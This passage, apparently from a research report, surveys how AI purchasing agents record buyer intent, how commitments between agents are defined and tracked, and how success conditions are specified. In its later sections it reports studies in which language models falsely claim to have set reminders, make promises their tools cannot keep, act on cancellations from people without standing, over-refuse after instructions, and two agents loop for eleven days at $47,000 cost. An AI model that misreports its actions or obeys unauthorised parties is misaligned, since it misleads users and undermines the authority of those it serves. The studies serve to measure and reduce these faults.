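Much of the risk therefore lies in translating the instruction into the fields, a step that AP2 places outside its scope. Neither mandate has a standard field for the buyer's original words. Someone who reads the records later can confirm that the agent booked a hotel from the approved list, but not whether the buyer had asked for "really nice" or "cheap and central". One reason to leave the words out is that AP2 aims to protect the buyer's conversations with the agent.

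### Verifiable Intent and Intent Services

On 5 March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, described the problem as knowing whether an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more" (Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*).

Verifiable Intent uses up to three layers of signed records. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs the first, which ties a person's identity to a means of payment and lasts about a year. The person signs the second, which contains the constraints. "Immediate" mode uses only these two layers, because the person confirms the final values and the agent only forwards them. In "autonomous" mode, the agent chooses the products, creates the checkout and adds a third layer. The project's own description leaves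 dispute resolution out of scope, as AP2 does.

The two systems overlap, and Google and Mastercard have contributed them to the FIDO Alliance. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify it as evidence. An issuer could then check what the buyer approved without relying on the agent company's private logs. Kaushik also warns that, without coordination, payment protocols will diverge in how they represent consent and constraints, which he calls "semantic fragmentation".

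Verifiable Intent's constraints, like AP2's, describe the transaction. An individual draft, not a standard, posted at the IETF, the organisation that publishes many internet standards, argues that some requirements concern conditions around a purchase that the mandate itself cannot settle. It would add a family of "environment" constraints, each requiring cryptographic evidence before the agent could proceed. The draft sets rules for what counts as an environment constraint but leaves the details of each one for later. The price in the shoe example fits Verifiable Intent as it stands, but somebody would still need to define "really nice" in either kind of constraint.

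EMVCo, the technical body that maintains card payment specifications, is working on limits that last over time. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa own it jointly, as Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes. On 1 September 2026, EMVCo published a draft framework for "Intent Services", through which companies involved in a payment could register a buyer's intent, look it up and update its status.

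PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a buyer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Four purchases of $80 would each be within the limit, but together they come to $320. A shop that sees only its own sale can't detect the overspending. With a shared record of the total, any participant with access could see that the fourth purchase exceeds the limit.

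The draft includes data fields for registering intent and tracking its state. EMVCo (2026) presents the service as a complement to Verifiable Intent that would help participants interpret the buyer's intent consistently. A shared total would help with the arithmetic, but participants would still need a shared definition of groceries to determine whether wine or cat food counts. Similarly, several companies could look up the request for a "really nice" hotel in one register and still disagree about what "really nice" means. Public comments on the draft closed on 30 September, and nobody has to adopt it.

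### American Express and subjective requests

On 14 April 2026, American Express announced a developer kit for agent purchases and Amex Agent Purchase Protection, a commitment to financially back purchases that registered agents make for its cardholders. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* explains that the protection is meant for eligible purchases that the cardholder authorised but did not intend. A chain of valid mandates cannot catch these errors.

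The kit includes a service called Intent Intelligence. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the service's purpose as capturing a cardholder's purchase intent accurately enough to support authentication, authorisation and disputes. The description doesn't specify whether intent is recorded as typed fields, prose or both, but the company's terms for the planned protection give some indication of what it expects to be able to check. Claims may be unavailable where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and the examples include "best" and "really nice". Full terms are still to come.

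On that wording, a cardholder who asked for shoes in size 43 and received size 41 has a claim that American Express could check, provided the record includes the size. A claim about "the cheapest direct flight" is less certain, because someone would have to have saved evidence of a lower fare for the same trip at the same moment. The guest who asked for a "really nice" hotel would probably have no claim.

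Tearsheet illustrates American Express's protection with a request for a "quiet hotel room under $250". The agent books a room within the price, but next to a busy street. The cardholder authorised the purchase but nobody intended it, yet "quiet" is close to the words that American Express gives as grounds for refusing a claim. The exclusion is understandable, since a company that covers losses needs some way to tell whether a loss occurred. A cardholder who asked for a room facing the courtyard would have a stronger claim, if the hotel's listing recorded which way each room faced.

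## What a commitment between two agents is

When the supplier promises the customer a quarterly report, it makes a commitment. Researchers on multiagent systems, in which independently built agents deal with one another, have studied commitments since the 1980s. Many of them write a commitment as a relation with four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor promises the creditor that if the antecedent becomes true, the consequent will become true too. "Deliver Q1 analytics report by March 15" has no condition, so its antecedent is simply "true". Suppose that the supplier instead makes delivery conditional on payment:

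C(supplier, customer, the customer pays $4,000 by 1 March, the supplier delivers the Q1 report by 15 March)

The creditor is the party that receives the promise, though someone else may benefit from it. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of a shipper that promises a merchant to deliver a package to the merchant's customer. The merchant is the creditor, so the merchant can release the shipper from the promise but the customer cannot.

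### Seven operations

Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, lists seven operations on a commitment. Applied to the report, they work as follows:

| Operation | What brings it about | In the report example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor makes the promise | The supplier's agent sends the offer |
| Detach | The antecedent becomes true, so the promise becomes unconditional | The customer pays $4,000 on time |
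| Discharge | The consequent becomes true | The report arrives on time |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The supplier says it will not deliver |
| Release | The creditor lets the debtor off | The customer says it no longer needs the report |
| Delegate | A new debtor replaces the old one | The supplier hands the job to a research firm |
| Assign | A new creditor replaces the old one | The customer transfers its claim to a subsidiary |

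If the customer pays on time and the report never comes, the supplier has violated the commitment. If neither the payment nor the report arrives, the commitment expires and nobody has violated it. If the supplier delivers the report before the customer pays, that discharges the commitment but doesn't oblige the customer to pay, because this commitment binds only the supplier. Obliging the customer to pay requires a separate commitment, with the customer as debtor.

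In Singh's account, a supplier that delegates its commitment to a research firm remains ultimately responsible to the customer if the firm misses the deadline. A record with a single "debtor" field that the parties overwrite would no longer show the supplier's responsibility.

Singh and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology into the field, disagree about whether a commitment requires the creditor's acceptance. Castelfranchi says it does, since otherwise an agent could "commit" to harming somebody. Singh replies that a merchant's offer is valid as soon as the merchant makes it, even if the customer stays silent for a week and then buys. A creditor that doesn't want the commitment can ignore it or release the debtor. When acceptance does matter, the parties can write it into the antecedent, as in "if you commit to pay on receipt, I will send the goods".

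Singh also lets debtors cancel whenever they like, but he places each commitment within an organisational context, such as an online marketplace, that can penalise an unjustified cancellation. A merchant that cancels and refunds the buyer because a tsunami destroyed the factory might face no penalty, while one that cancels because the price has risen might lose its right to trade. The four-part formula doesn't contain the rule that separates these cases. Two companies whose agents deal directly, without a marketplace, would have to agree on such a rule or rely on contract law.

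### Intentions, predictions, permissions and obligations

An intention belongs to one agent, and other agents may not know about it. Singh illustrates the difference between an intention and a commitment with an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every ticketed passenger, but it can't intend to board them all. If 20 people miss the flight, it breaks no commitment. If more than 100 turn up, it compensates those it leaves behind and still profits from overbooking on average.

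A prediction doesn't bind anyone to bring about the outcome. If the supplier writes that the report "should be ready by mid-March" and it isn't, the supplier was wrong but may not have broken a promise. The wording alone doesn't always determine whether a message makes a commitment. As Singh points out, a broker's price quote for a stock only reports the last known price, while a merchant's quote is usually an offer to sell. How long an offer lasts also depends on convention, perhaps 30 days between businesses but a minute for an airline ticket. Two agents that follow different conventions could exchange identical messages and disagree about whether a commitment exists.

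Singh allows that a speaker can commit to a claim. He calls this a dialectical commitment, as distinct from a practical commitment to bring something about. One could read an A2A server's "completed" status as a dialectical commitment to the client that the task finished successfully. The client could then hold the server to that claim, although A2A doesn't define the status this way.

A permission, such as the customer's signed mandate, allows an action without requiring it.

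An obligation can exist without a creditor and without the consent of the party it binds. For example, a law may require the supplier to file annual accounts, and no customer can waive that duty. An active commitment corresponds to a directed obligation, which one agent owes to another. But Singh notes that a commitment arises from the debtor's own communications, while a system's designer or a lawmaker can impose an obligation. The parties can also delegate, assign or release a commitment.

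### From private beliefs to public promises

Researchers call the semantics of KQML and FIPA-ACL mentalist because it defined the meaning of a message by the agents' beliefs and intentions. If a promise counts only when the supplier's agent intends to deliver, the customer can't tell whether it has received one.

Social semantics instead defines a message by its effect on public relationships between the parties. An offer creates a commitment, a rejection releases the debtor from it, and a payment makes the commitment's antecedent true. Singh illustrates the advantage with a friend who promises him a lift to the airport and doesn't appear. Even if the friend is entirely trustworthy and forgot or had an emergency, he has violated the commitment, and anyone who knows of the promise and sees that he didn't come can establish this. His reasons matter afterwards, in deciding whether to excuse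 him.

Some researchers tried to keep the mental vocabulary by defining a commitment between agents as a mutual belief. Each agent believes that the promise will be kept, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh has three objections:

- If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, the offer stands even if Alessia suspects that Bianca doesn't mean it. Alessia could complain if Bianca went back on it, but with no mutual belief there would be nothing to complain about.
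- Mutual belief is fragile. A doubt at the hundredth level of "she believes that I believe" would dissolve it, and Bianca would be free of her promise.
- Agents that communicate by messages with unpredictable delays generally can't establish a mutual belief at all, because no sender can be sure that its latest message has arrived.

Singh therefore rates compliance as "unverifiable" under the mentalist approach. He is one of the main advocates of the social approach, while Castelfranchi still ties commitments closely to beliefs and goals. Singh concedes that a debtor is more likely to keep a promise that its own goals support. So a customer choosing a supplier would like to know the supplier's goals, even though it doesn't need them to judge whether the report arrived.

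Even when a promise is public, outsiders may be unable to check whether it was kept. Singh imagines a merchant that commits to supplying the oldest item in its inventory, and asks how the buyer would know whether it did. A promise that the supplier's most experienced analyst will write the report has the same problem.

### Computing the state of a commitment

If the parties define commitments over recorded events, software can work out which ones the debtor has kept. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, present a language for this. Each type of event is a database table, and each row has a timestamp and a key, such as an order number, that identifies it. A commitment specifies which events create, detach and discharge it, and by when. The report promise, with deadlines counted in days from earlier events, could look like this:

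```
commitment ReportDelivery supplier to customer
create     Offer
detach     Payment [, Offer + 10]
discharge  Report [, Payment + 5]
```

The customer has ten days from the offer to pay, and the supplier has five days from the payment to deliver. Let c, r and u stand for the conditions in the create, detach and discharge lines. Cupid then defines five states:

| State | Definition | In the report example |
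|---|---|---|
| Created | c | The supplier made the offer |
| Detached | c and r | The customer also paid in time |
| Discharged | (c and u) or (r and u) | The report arrived in time |
| Expired | c except r | The customer didn't pay in time |
| Violated | (c and r) except u | The customer paid, but the report didn't arrive in time |

"X except Y" means that X happened and Y did not happen within its time limits. Each definition becomes an ordinary database query, so a company can list every violated commitment in its records.

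Cupid also has an exact rule for deadlines. An event must happen before the end of its interval, so an event at the final instant is too late. Cupid can't determine what the two companies meant by "by March 15", but they would have to enter a single instant, such as the start or end of that day. Either choice would settle whether a report that arrived at noon was late.

Without this precision, a plausible formula can mean something absurd. Chopra and Singh start with the commitment "for every price and every item, if the customer pays the price, the merchant delivers the item". Taken literally, this means that one payment obliges the merchant to deliver every item. A later version ties delivery to the payment but lets the customer fill in both the item and the price, so the merchant must supply any item at any price the customer chooses. The solution is to take both values from the merchant's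 offer and link the payment to that offer by its key.

If a customer orders two reports and the payment record has no key, such as an order number, no query can match the payment to either order. Chopra and Singh prove that a commitment whose events aren't linked by keys is vacuous, meaning that no set of records can detach or discharge it.

A badly chosen deadline can make a commitment impossible to violate. If the supplier must deliver within five days of the customer's approval of an outline, and the customer never approves one, the five days never start. Chopra and Singh show that a commitment avoids this problem if its delivery deadline is finite and is measured only from the commitment's own creation or detachment. The one-line JACS sample that creates a commitment to "Deliver report" has no deadline, so in Cupid's terms the supplier could postpone delivery forever without violating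 the commitment.

One commitment can also depend on the state of another. In the Cupid paper, a merchant promises to refund 110% of the payment within nine days if it violates its delivery commitment. The report record from JACS had no agreed consequence for failure, and a nested commitment like this would supply one. The same kind of query also detects when the refund fails to arrive.

### When debtor and creditor have different records

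A Cupid query runs on one agent's database. The supplier and the customer each have their own, and messages take time to travel, so the same query can give them different answers.

*Generalized Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) gives an example of how two agents can come to disagree about a commitment. Alice offers to sell Bob a book for $12. Bob pays, but Alice has already sent a cancellation, and the two messages cross. Neither has lied or misread a message, but Bob has a record of a paid order and expects the book, while Alice has a record of a payment for a cancelled offer and thinks she owes nothing.

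The debtor and creditor are aligned if, whenever the creditor can infer a commitment from the messages it has seen, the debtor can infer it too. The risk is that the creditor expects something the debtor doesn't know it owes. A debtor that believes it owes more than the creditor expects doesn't create this risk, so the definition doesn't require the creditor to infer every commitment the debtor can.

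Chopra and Singh's solution has three main rules:

1. Every commitment and event carries a transaction identifier. A cancellation or release ends the whole transaction permanently, whatever order the messages arrive in.
2. Once an agent learns that part of a transaction has taken place, such as a payment or delivery, it can't add new commitments to that transaction.
3. A creditor must notify the debtor when the antecedent becomes true, and a debtor must notify the creditor when the consequent does.

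If agents follow these rules and every message eventually arrives, a misaligned pair will provably progress towards alignment. An earlier version required messages to arrive in the order the sender sent them, and guaranteed alignment only when no messages were in transit. The new version has neither restriction.

When Alice's cancellation reaches Bob, it ends the transaction in his records too, and both now infer that she owes him nothing. Alignment guarantees that they agree on what she owes, but not that the outcome is fair. In this case, Bob has paid $12 and has no book. A promise to refund him would have to be made outside the transaction, because the cancellation removes every commitment inside it.

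It also doesn't guarantee that the companies agree on what the words mean. Both could infer that the supplier owes "delivered(Q1 report)" and still have different quarters in mind. The proof treats "delivered" as a symbol that is true or false and assumes both sides apply it to the same facts.

*Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) automates much of the notification. It starts from a protocol in BSPL, a language that specifies the information each message needs instead of the order of the messages. The sender of a message creates the values marked "out" and must already know the values marked "in". In the paper's example, a merchant's quote creates an order number, an item and a price, and the customer's payment message requires the order number. The customer therefore can't pay before receiving the quote, even though no rule sets the order of the messages.

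BSPL determines when an agent can send a message, and Cupid determines when it ought to. Given a protocol and a set of commitments, Tosca adds the forwarding messages the parties need to stay aligned. Suppose the customer pays an escrow service that holds the money until delivery. The customer knows that the merchant must ship, but the merchant doesn't know about the payment. Tosca adds a message in which the customer forwards the payment record to the merchant. Similarly, if a separate shipper delivers late, the customer can see the violation, but the merchant can't unless someone forwards the delivery record.

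Tosca makes alignment possible but doesn't force any agent to forward anything. A customer could withhold evidence of a late delivery to embarrass the supplier. King and colleagues also assume that delays and differences between clocks don't change what either side concludes. They recommend time limits about ten times the largest delay or clock error. Five days is ample by that standard, but a report that arrives within a second of the deadline could be on time by one company's clock and late by the other's.

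### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

All of this work assumes that agents create, keep and cancel commitments deliberately, but a language model can create one in passing by writing "I'll remind you tomorrow".

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that an agent's software gives it no way to keep. For example, a chatbot without a scheduler doesn't run again until the user writes, so its promise to send a reminder the next morning is empty from the start. Under social semantics, the chatbot has still made a commitment, which it will violate when the reminder is due.

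The researchers gave models 293 requests for later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They tested five setups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three each added a scheduler, a memory or a ticketing system to these. A separate model extracted the promises from each reply and judged its other claims, while fixed rules determined whether the setup could carry out the promises. A reply failed if the model promised something the setup couldn't do, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something feasible without calling the tool needed to do it.

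With no tools and no information about their setup, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made empty promises in 37.2% of replies and false claims such as "Done! I've set a reminder" in 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. The rate fell to 14.8% when the models had a scheduler. Excluding replies that mainly asked for details, the models still failed to make the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. Without tools, the failure rate of GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was only 4.4%, mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked.

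The exact rates deserve some caution. The checker tended to label replies as empty promises when human annotators labelled them as honest refusals or questions. If every such disagreement counts in the models' favour, the rate falls from 45.9% to no less than 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own. The researchers wrote about half of the requests from templates, and these requests drew more failures than those from real voice-assistant or customer-support data.

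They then tried three remedies. Telling the models what their setup could do cut failures by 20.9 percentage points without tools but made no difference with a scheduler. Explicit instructions to call the right tool or refuse cut failures by 40.6 points without tools and 4.4 points with a scheduler, but the models then refused more reminders they could have set. Running the checker on each reply and rewriting those that failed worked best, cutting failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 points with a scheduler, with few extra refusals. However, rewriting a reply only stops the user from relying on a reminder that was never set, and doesn't set one.

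This check can be run immediately, because the agent's configuration already determines whether the promise is empty. The supplier could run it on its own agent before the agent promises a report, but the customer's agent usually lacks the necessary access to the configuration, since in A2A the client never sees the server's tools.

### Whose word cancels a promise

In the commitment life cycle, the creditor can release the debtor, but a bystander can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models follow this rule in a simulated office chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later, the assistant gets a message telling it not to book the room. The message may come from Alice, a colleague she named to decide for her, another colleague,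 her manager or a bot.

Only Alice, someone she authorised, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise. Seniority alone doesn't give someone that authority. If a colleague reports that Alice has cancelled, the assistant should ask Alice, and if someone claims that the room is closed on Friday, it should check. The researchers built 1,440 episodes from 15 such situations, with and without a written policy on who may cancel, and reported results on 1,080 of them.

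A model can fail by carrying out a promise after a valid release, or by dropping it on the word of someone without standing. In the table, each pair gives the rate without and then with the policy:

| Model | Carried out despite a valid release | Dropped on the word of someone without standing, without asking the creditor | Fully correct episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 62% | 18%, 13% | 32%, 44% |
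| Gemma-4-12B | 53%, 43% | 19%, 5% | 36%, 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32%, 25% | 61%, 56% | 25%, 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, 8% | 64%, 21% | 35%, 63% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21%, 49% | 58%, 24% | 29%, 49% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0%, 0% | 28%, 1% | 50%, 81% |

The smallest Qwen model typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation ("Understood") and then booked the room anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen model kept track of her cancellations but also accepted them from almost anyone. Without a policy, it dropped the promise after a colleague's direct cancellation in 89% of runs. gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83% of runs, although it usually asked Alice when the colleague only hinted at cancelling. Some of the dropped promises reflect forgetting rather than obedience, since Llama dropped the promise in 64% of runs in which nobody had cancelled it.

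Five of the six models also let a bystander revive a cancelled promise. After Alice cancelled and a colleague wrote "go ahead with it after all", each of the five acted on the colleague's message in at least 67% of runs without a policy. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%.

Wei and colleagues then added the missing information in stages. They first added a note after every message identifying the person to whom the promise was owed, which reduced unauthorised releases in most models. But some models became worse at respecting valid releases, because the note still listed the commitment as open after Alice had cancelled it. Gemma's rate of carrying out released promises rose from 53% to 74%. When the researchers added the commitment's current status to the note, the rate fell to 32%.

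In a further test, five of the models kept their own ledger of commitments, recording the creditor, the status and who had changed it. With the ledger but no policy, four of the five almost stopped carrying out released promises, but all five recorded invalid releases as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, too little to rule out chance.

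The chats were scripted and in English, and the creditors were colleagues within one company, so the results may not carry over to agents that negotiate across companies. Still, the ledger experiment suggests that a shared record such as a JACS commitment needs a rule for who may change its status as well as a history of the changes.

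## Success conditions: stating what counts as done

Two companies that agree on who owes the quarterly report and who may cancel it still need a success condition for its delivery. Stated exactly, a success condition is a predicate, or true-or-false test, over observable states within a time window. A state is the set of facts at one moment, such as which files are on the customer's server. It is observable if a source that both companies accept records those facts. The window is the period in which the test must come out true.

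Let s(t) be the state at time t, P the predicate and W the window. A promise to bring something about, such as the delivery of a report, succeeds if

P(s(t)) is true for at least one t in W.

A promise to keep something going, such as a website that stays online all month, succeeds only if

P(s(t)) is true for every t in W.

Like the claim that a firm approved every email, the second kind of promise takes a complete record to confirm.

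The start of the window matters as well as the end. If last year's Q1 report is still on the customer's server, the test "a Q1 report is on the server" is true before the supplier has done anything. A better test is whether a report arrived after 15 January, the start date in the JACS record.

### The report condition, loosely and exactly

"The supplier has delivered the Q1 analytics report by March 15" is a loose success condition. To make it exact, the supplier and the customer must settle six things. In this example, the report analyses the customer's sales, and both companies take Q1 to mean the fiscal quarter that ended on 31 December 2025.

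| What to settle | Loose version | Exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | A report and its arrival | Arrival time, file format, number of charts, and which orders the report covers |
| Source | Not stated | The customer's upload server for the arrival time; for the orders, a data file sent with the PDF, compared with the customer's sales database |
| Units | "Q1" | Times in UTC; orders dated 1 October to 31 December 2025, counted by order number |
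| Deadline and clock | "By March 15" | Before midnight UTC at the end of 15 March 2026, by the upload server's clock |
| Tolerance | Not stated | 60 seconds on the deadline; up to 1% of the orders may be missing |
| If nobody can observe the result | Not stated | If the server is down at the deadline, the verdict is "undecided" and the supplier has 24 hours to deliver once it is back |

In normal operation, the predicate then has six lines, all of which must be true:

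```
arrived                       >= 2026-01-15T00:00:00Z
arrived                       <  2026-03-16T00:01:00Z
format                        =  PDF
charts                        >= 1
share of Q1 orders included   >= 99%
orders from other dates       =  0
```

A report that arrives at noon UTC on 15 March is now on time, and a report on sales since January fails. The tolerance prevents disputes over clocks that differ by a few seconds, but it only moves the cut-off, so a report that arrives at 00:01:00 is still late.

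The last row of the table determines who bears the risk when evidence is missing. If a missing record counted as a breach, a customer could avoid paying by switching off its server, and if it counted as success, the supplier could claim to have sent a report that nobody received.

### Outputs, processes and effects

All six lines test an output, which is what the supplier hands over. Output conditions are usually the easiest to check because the evidence comes with the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand over tasks, gives computer code as an easy case, since the customer can run tests on it. Some properties of an output are much harder to check. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a report full of charts may rest on an unsuitable analysis, and that a client without expertise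 may be unable to tell.

A process condition concerns how the supplier does the work. It might require a human analyst to review the draft, or forbid the supplier from sharing the customer's data. Checking this requires evidence from inside the supplier's operation. Tomašev and colleagues consider monitoring the process essential for long or critical tasks, and for those where the method matters as much as the result. But it costs more, and the supplier may regard its methods as trade secrets. A language model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how the model worked, because the reasoning doesn't always match what happened inside the model.

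An effect condition concerns what the work changes, for example that the customer's delivery costs fall by 5% by 30 June. This is closest to the customer's reason for buying a report. The customer can measure its costs, but the companies would have to agree on a starting figure and on how much of any fall came from the report rather than from cheaper fuel. The customer might also ignore the report's advice, so the supplier could do good work and still miss the target.

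Delivery doesn't always end the job, either. Li and colleagues note that an engineer's agent may have to maintain code after delivering it. The report's supplier could promise to correct any error the customer finds within 30 days. That promise would need its own success condition and time window.

### WS-Agreement's guarantee terms

Machine-readable conditions of this kind have existed since at least the 2000s. WS-Agreement is a format for agreements about computing services, such as running a large calculation on another organisation's machines. The GRAAP Working Group (2005) wrote it for the Global Grid Forum, a standards body for shared computing. According to StandICT.eu's *Web Services Agreement Specification*, the standard appeared in May 2007, and a later revision corrected only typos and formatting.

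In the September 2005 draft, each promise about the quality of a service is a "guarantee term" with five parts:

| Part | What it specifies | In the report example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligated party | Who owes the guarantee | The supplier |
| Service scope | Which services it covers | The Q1 report, but not the supplier's weekly updates |
| Qualifying condition | What must hold for the guarantee to apply | The customer gave access to its sales data by 1 February |
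| Service level objective | The condition to meet | The six-line predicate |
| Business value | Importance, penalties and rewards | A $400 penalty for each day of delay |

The qualifying condition works much like the antecedent of a commitment. In the draft's example, a bank's online service guarantees an average response time only on weekdays, and only while requests stay below a set rate. The customer can also have an obligation, such as sending a file that the provider needs before it can start a calculation.

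Each penalty has an assessment interval, which affects the amount owed. If the report is three days late and the companies assess the $400 penalty daily, the supplier owes $1,200. If they assess it weekly, the supplier owes $400.

WS-Agreement also lets the parties define what each quantity means. They declare a variable with a name and a location, which points to the part of the agreement it concerns. If the location leaves the meaning unclear, they add a metric from a published vocabulary for the field. For example, the variable "CPUcount" uses a metric for the number of processors a job needs. WSAG4J is a program that implements the format. According to the *Guarantee Evaluation Example* in its documentation, a monitoring system records the state of the service while it runs, and the program looks up the variables in that record to get the values for the test.

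A guarantee can be "fulfilled", "violated" or "not determined". A guarantee that needs regular assessment gets a new state after each period, and a period without activity counts as "not determined". The service has its own states, including "completed", which means that the work has ended, whether or not it succeeded. But in A2A, "completed" means that the task finished successfully.

Users of WS-Agreement choose the language for writing conditions, and the GRAAP Working Group left verification out of the specification because it depends so heavily on the application. WSAG4J's *WS-Agreement Language* adds that both parties must already know the schema that describes the service. WS-Agreement would therefore give the two companies a place to define "Q1", but they would still have to write the definition.

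### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a similar format for agents built on language models. It begins with an incident from late 2025, in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. The system had no budget limit and no rule for when to stop.

An Agent Contract has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

- I is the input the agent receives, and O is the required output, including a minimum quality.
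- S is the set of tools and skills the agent may use.
- R is the resource budget, for example 100,000 tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) and 50 calls to outside services.
- T is the start time and the maximum duration.
- Φ is the set of success criteria.
- Ψ is the set of events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded.

Each success criterion φᵢ has a weight wᵢ. The agent fulfils the contract when

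Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

where 1[φᵢ] is 1 if the criterion is true and 0 if it is false, and θ is a threshold the parties choose.

This rule lets an agent make up for one failure with other successes, so the weights need care. Suppose the report earns 0.3 for arriving on time, 0.4 for covering the right quarter and 0.3 for having charts, with a threshold θ of 0.6. A punctual report with charts scores 0.6 and passes, even if it covers the wrong quarter. With a threshold of 0.65, it fails. If the weights add up to 1, a criterion is compulsory only if its weight is greater than 1 − θ. At 0.65, the right quarter is compulsory, but the supplier can deliver late as long as the report meets the other two criteria.

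In Agent Contracts, a contract that has started ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. In Ye and Tan's table of transitions, an agent that exceeds its budget has violated the contract, and one that runs out of time has let it expire. Cupid uses these words differently. A late report is a violation, and a commitment expires when the customer doesn't pay in time. Two companies that used different definitions and exchanged only the word "expired" could each conclude that the other was at fault. Agent Contracts also has no final state for a result that nobody can determine.

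The experiments mostly tested the resource limits. In the largest, agents attempted 70 programming problems twice, once under a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate was 52.9% with the contract and 60.0% without it. This difference of five problems was not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss of quality.

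In another experiment, a coordinating agent divided a token budget among three other agents on 50 research topics. The shares never added up to more than the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it. The system can count the tokens a language model call uses only after the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but can't interrupt the current one.

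Only one experiment focused on a success criterion. Agents wrote crisis messages for 24 scenarios, with or without a contract that set a minimum quality score of 0.80 and limited revisions. The contract reduced token use by 23% with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. Because the contract combined the minimum score with the revision limit, the result doesn't show how much the success criterion contributed.

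### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

Some conditions are hard to check however carefully the parties write them. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which an agent delegates a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

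The proposal also covers responsibility when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the customer (A) orders the report from the supplier (B), which hands the data analysis to a research firm (C). B checks C's analysis, obtains a signed statement from C, and sends the statement to A with the finished report. A then checks B's own work and uses the signed statement to confirm that B verified C's part. If an error by C causes A a loss, A claims against B under their contract, and B claims against C under theirs. B remains responsible to A for C's error, just as a debtor in Singh's account remains responsible after delegating a commitment.

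In a long delegation chain, the person who gave the original instruction can't inspect every subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority.

Splitting a task can still fail when every part passes. Suppose B has one agent extract the revenue from every order placed between October and December, and another extract every cost paid in those months. Both files are complete, cover the right dates and pass their checks. But many of the costs paid in October belong to September's orders, so when B subtracts total costs from total revenue, the profit figure in the report is wrong.

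If P₁ to Pₙ are the conditions on the parts and P is the condition on the whole, splitting is safe only if

P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ together imply P.

Someone has to establish this, usually by testing the assembled work. The proposal allows such a test, since A also verifies the work B did itself. But the rule requires splitting a task when the whole is too hard to verify, so a reliable test of the whole may not exist. In this example, a further condition requiring both files to cover the same order numbers would catch the error, if somebody thought of it beforehand.

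Some tasks don't split into checkable parts. A designer's agent could verify a logo's file format, colours and dimensions without learning whether the logo is good. Tomašev and colleagues use "design a compelling logo" as an example of a highly subjective task, which they expect to need human judgement and several rounds of feedback.

### When agents keep a commitment and fail the task

Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, measured the gap between keeping a promise and achieving its purpose by having pairs of agents cooperate in the video game Minecraft. In a typical task, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, but only agent B can see which of them has to build it. A should hand over planks if B is the builder, or the finished table if A is.

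Each agent's message lists the steps it will take and the steps it wants from its partner. If the two plans fit together, fixed rules turn them into commitments. One agent owes the other a delivery, and the second owes the finished work once it has received that delivery. Software then runs two separate checks:

- The commitment is fulfilled if the delivery took place and the promised outcome followed.
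- The task succeeds if the actions ran correctly, the result matches the original order, and the right agent did each part.

In one experiment, agent A proposed a plan and agent B gave feedback on whether to change it. With correct feedback and a ready-made first proposal, a DeepSeek model succeeded in 419 of 480 trials. The researchers then replaced the correct feedback with feedback that favored the wrong division of work. The agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, and the requested product reached its destination, but none of the 480 trials succeeded because the agents had divided the work wrongly.

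That zero is largely built into the experiment, since the researchers supplied the wrong division and counted the right one as part of success. A second result is more informative because the agents worked from written descriptions of their tasks. In these runs, 2,198 trials failed after the agents had formed a commitment. In 2,181 of them (99%), the agents had fulfilled a commitment to the wrong assignment. The other 17 failed because something went wrong while the agents carried out the work.

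How often a description is misread depends on the method used to interpret it. On 640 new descriptions, matching by text similarity chose the right assignment 82.19% of the time, a small local model 95.94%, and the DeepSeek model 99.97%. Each choice was between only two assignments, whereas a business request can usually be misread in many more ways. The tests also involved two agents in an unchanging game world with reliable messages.

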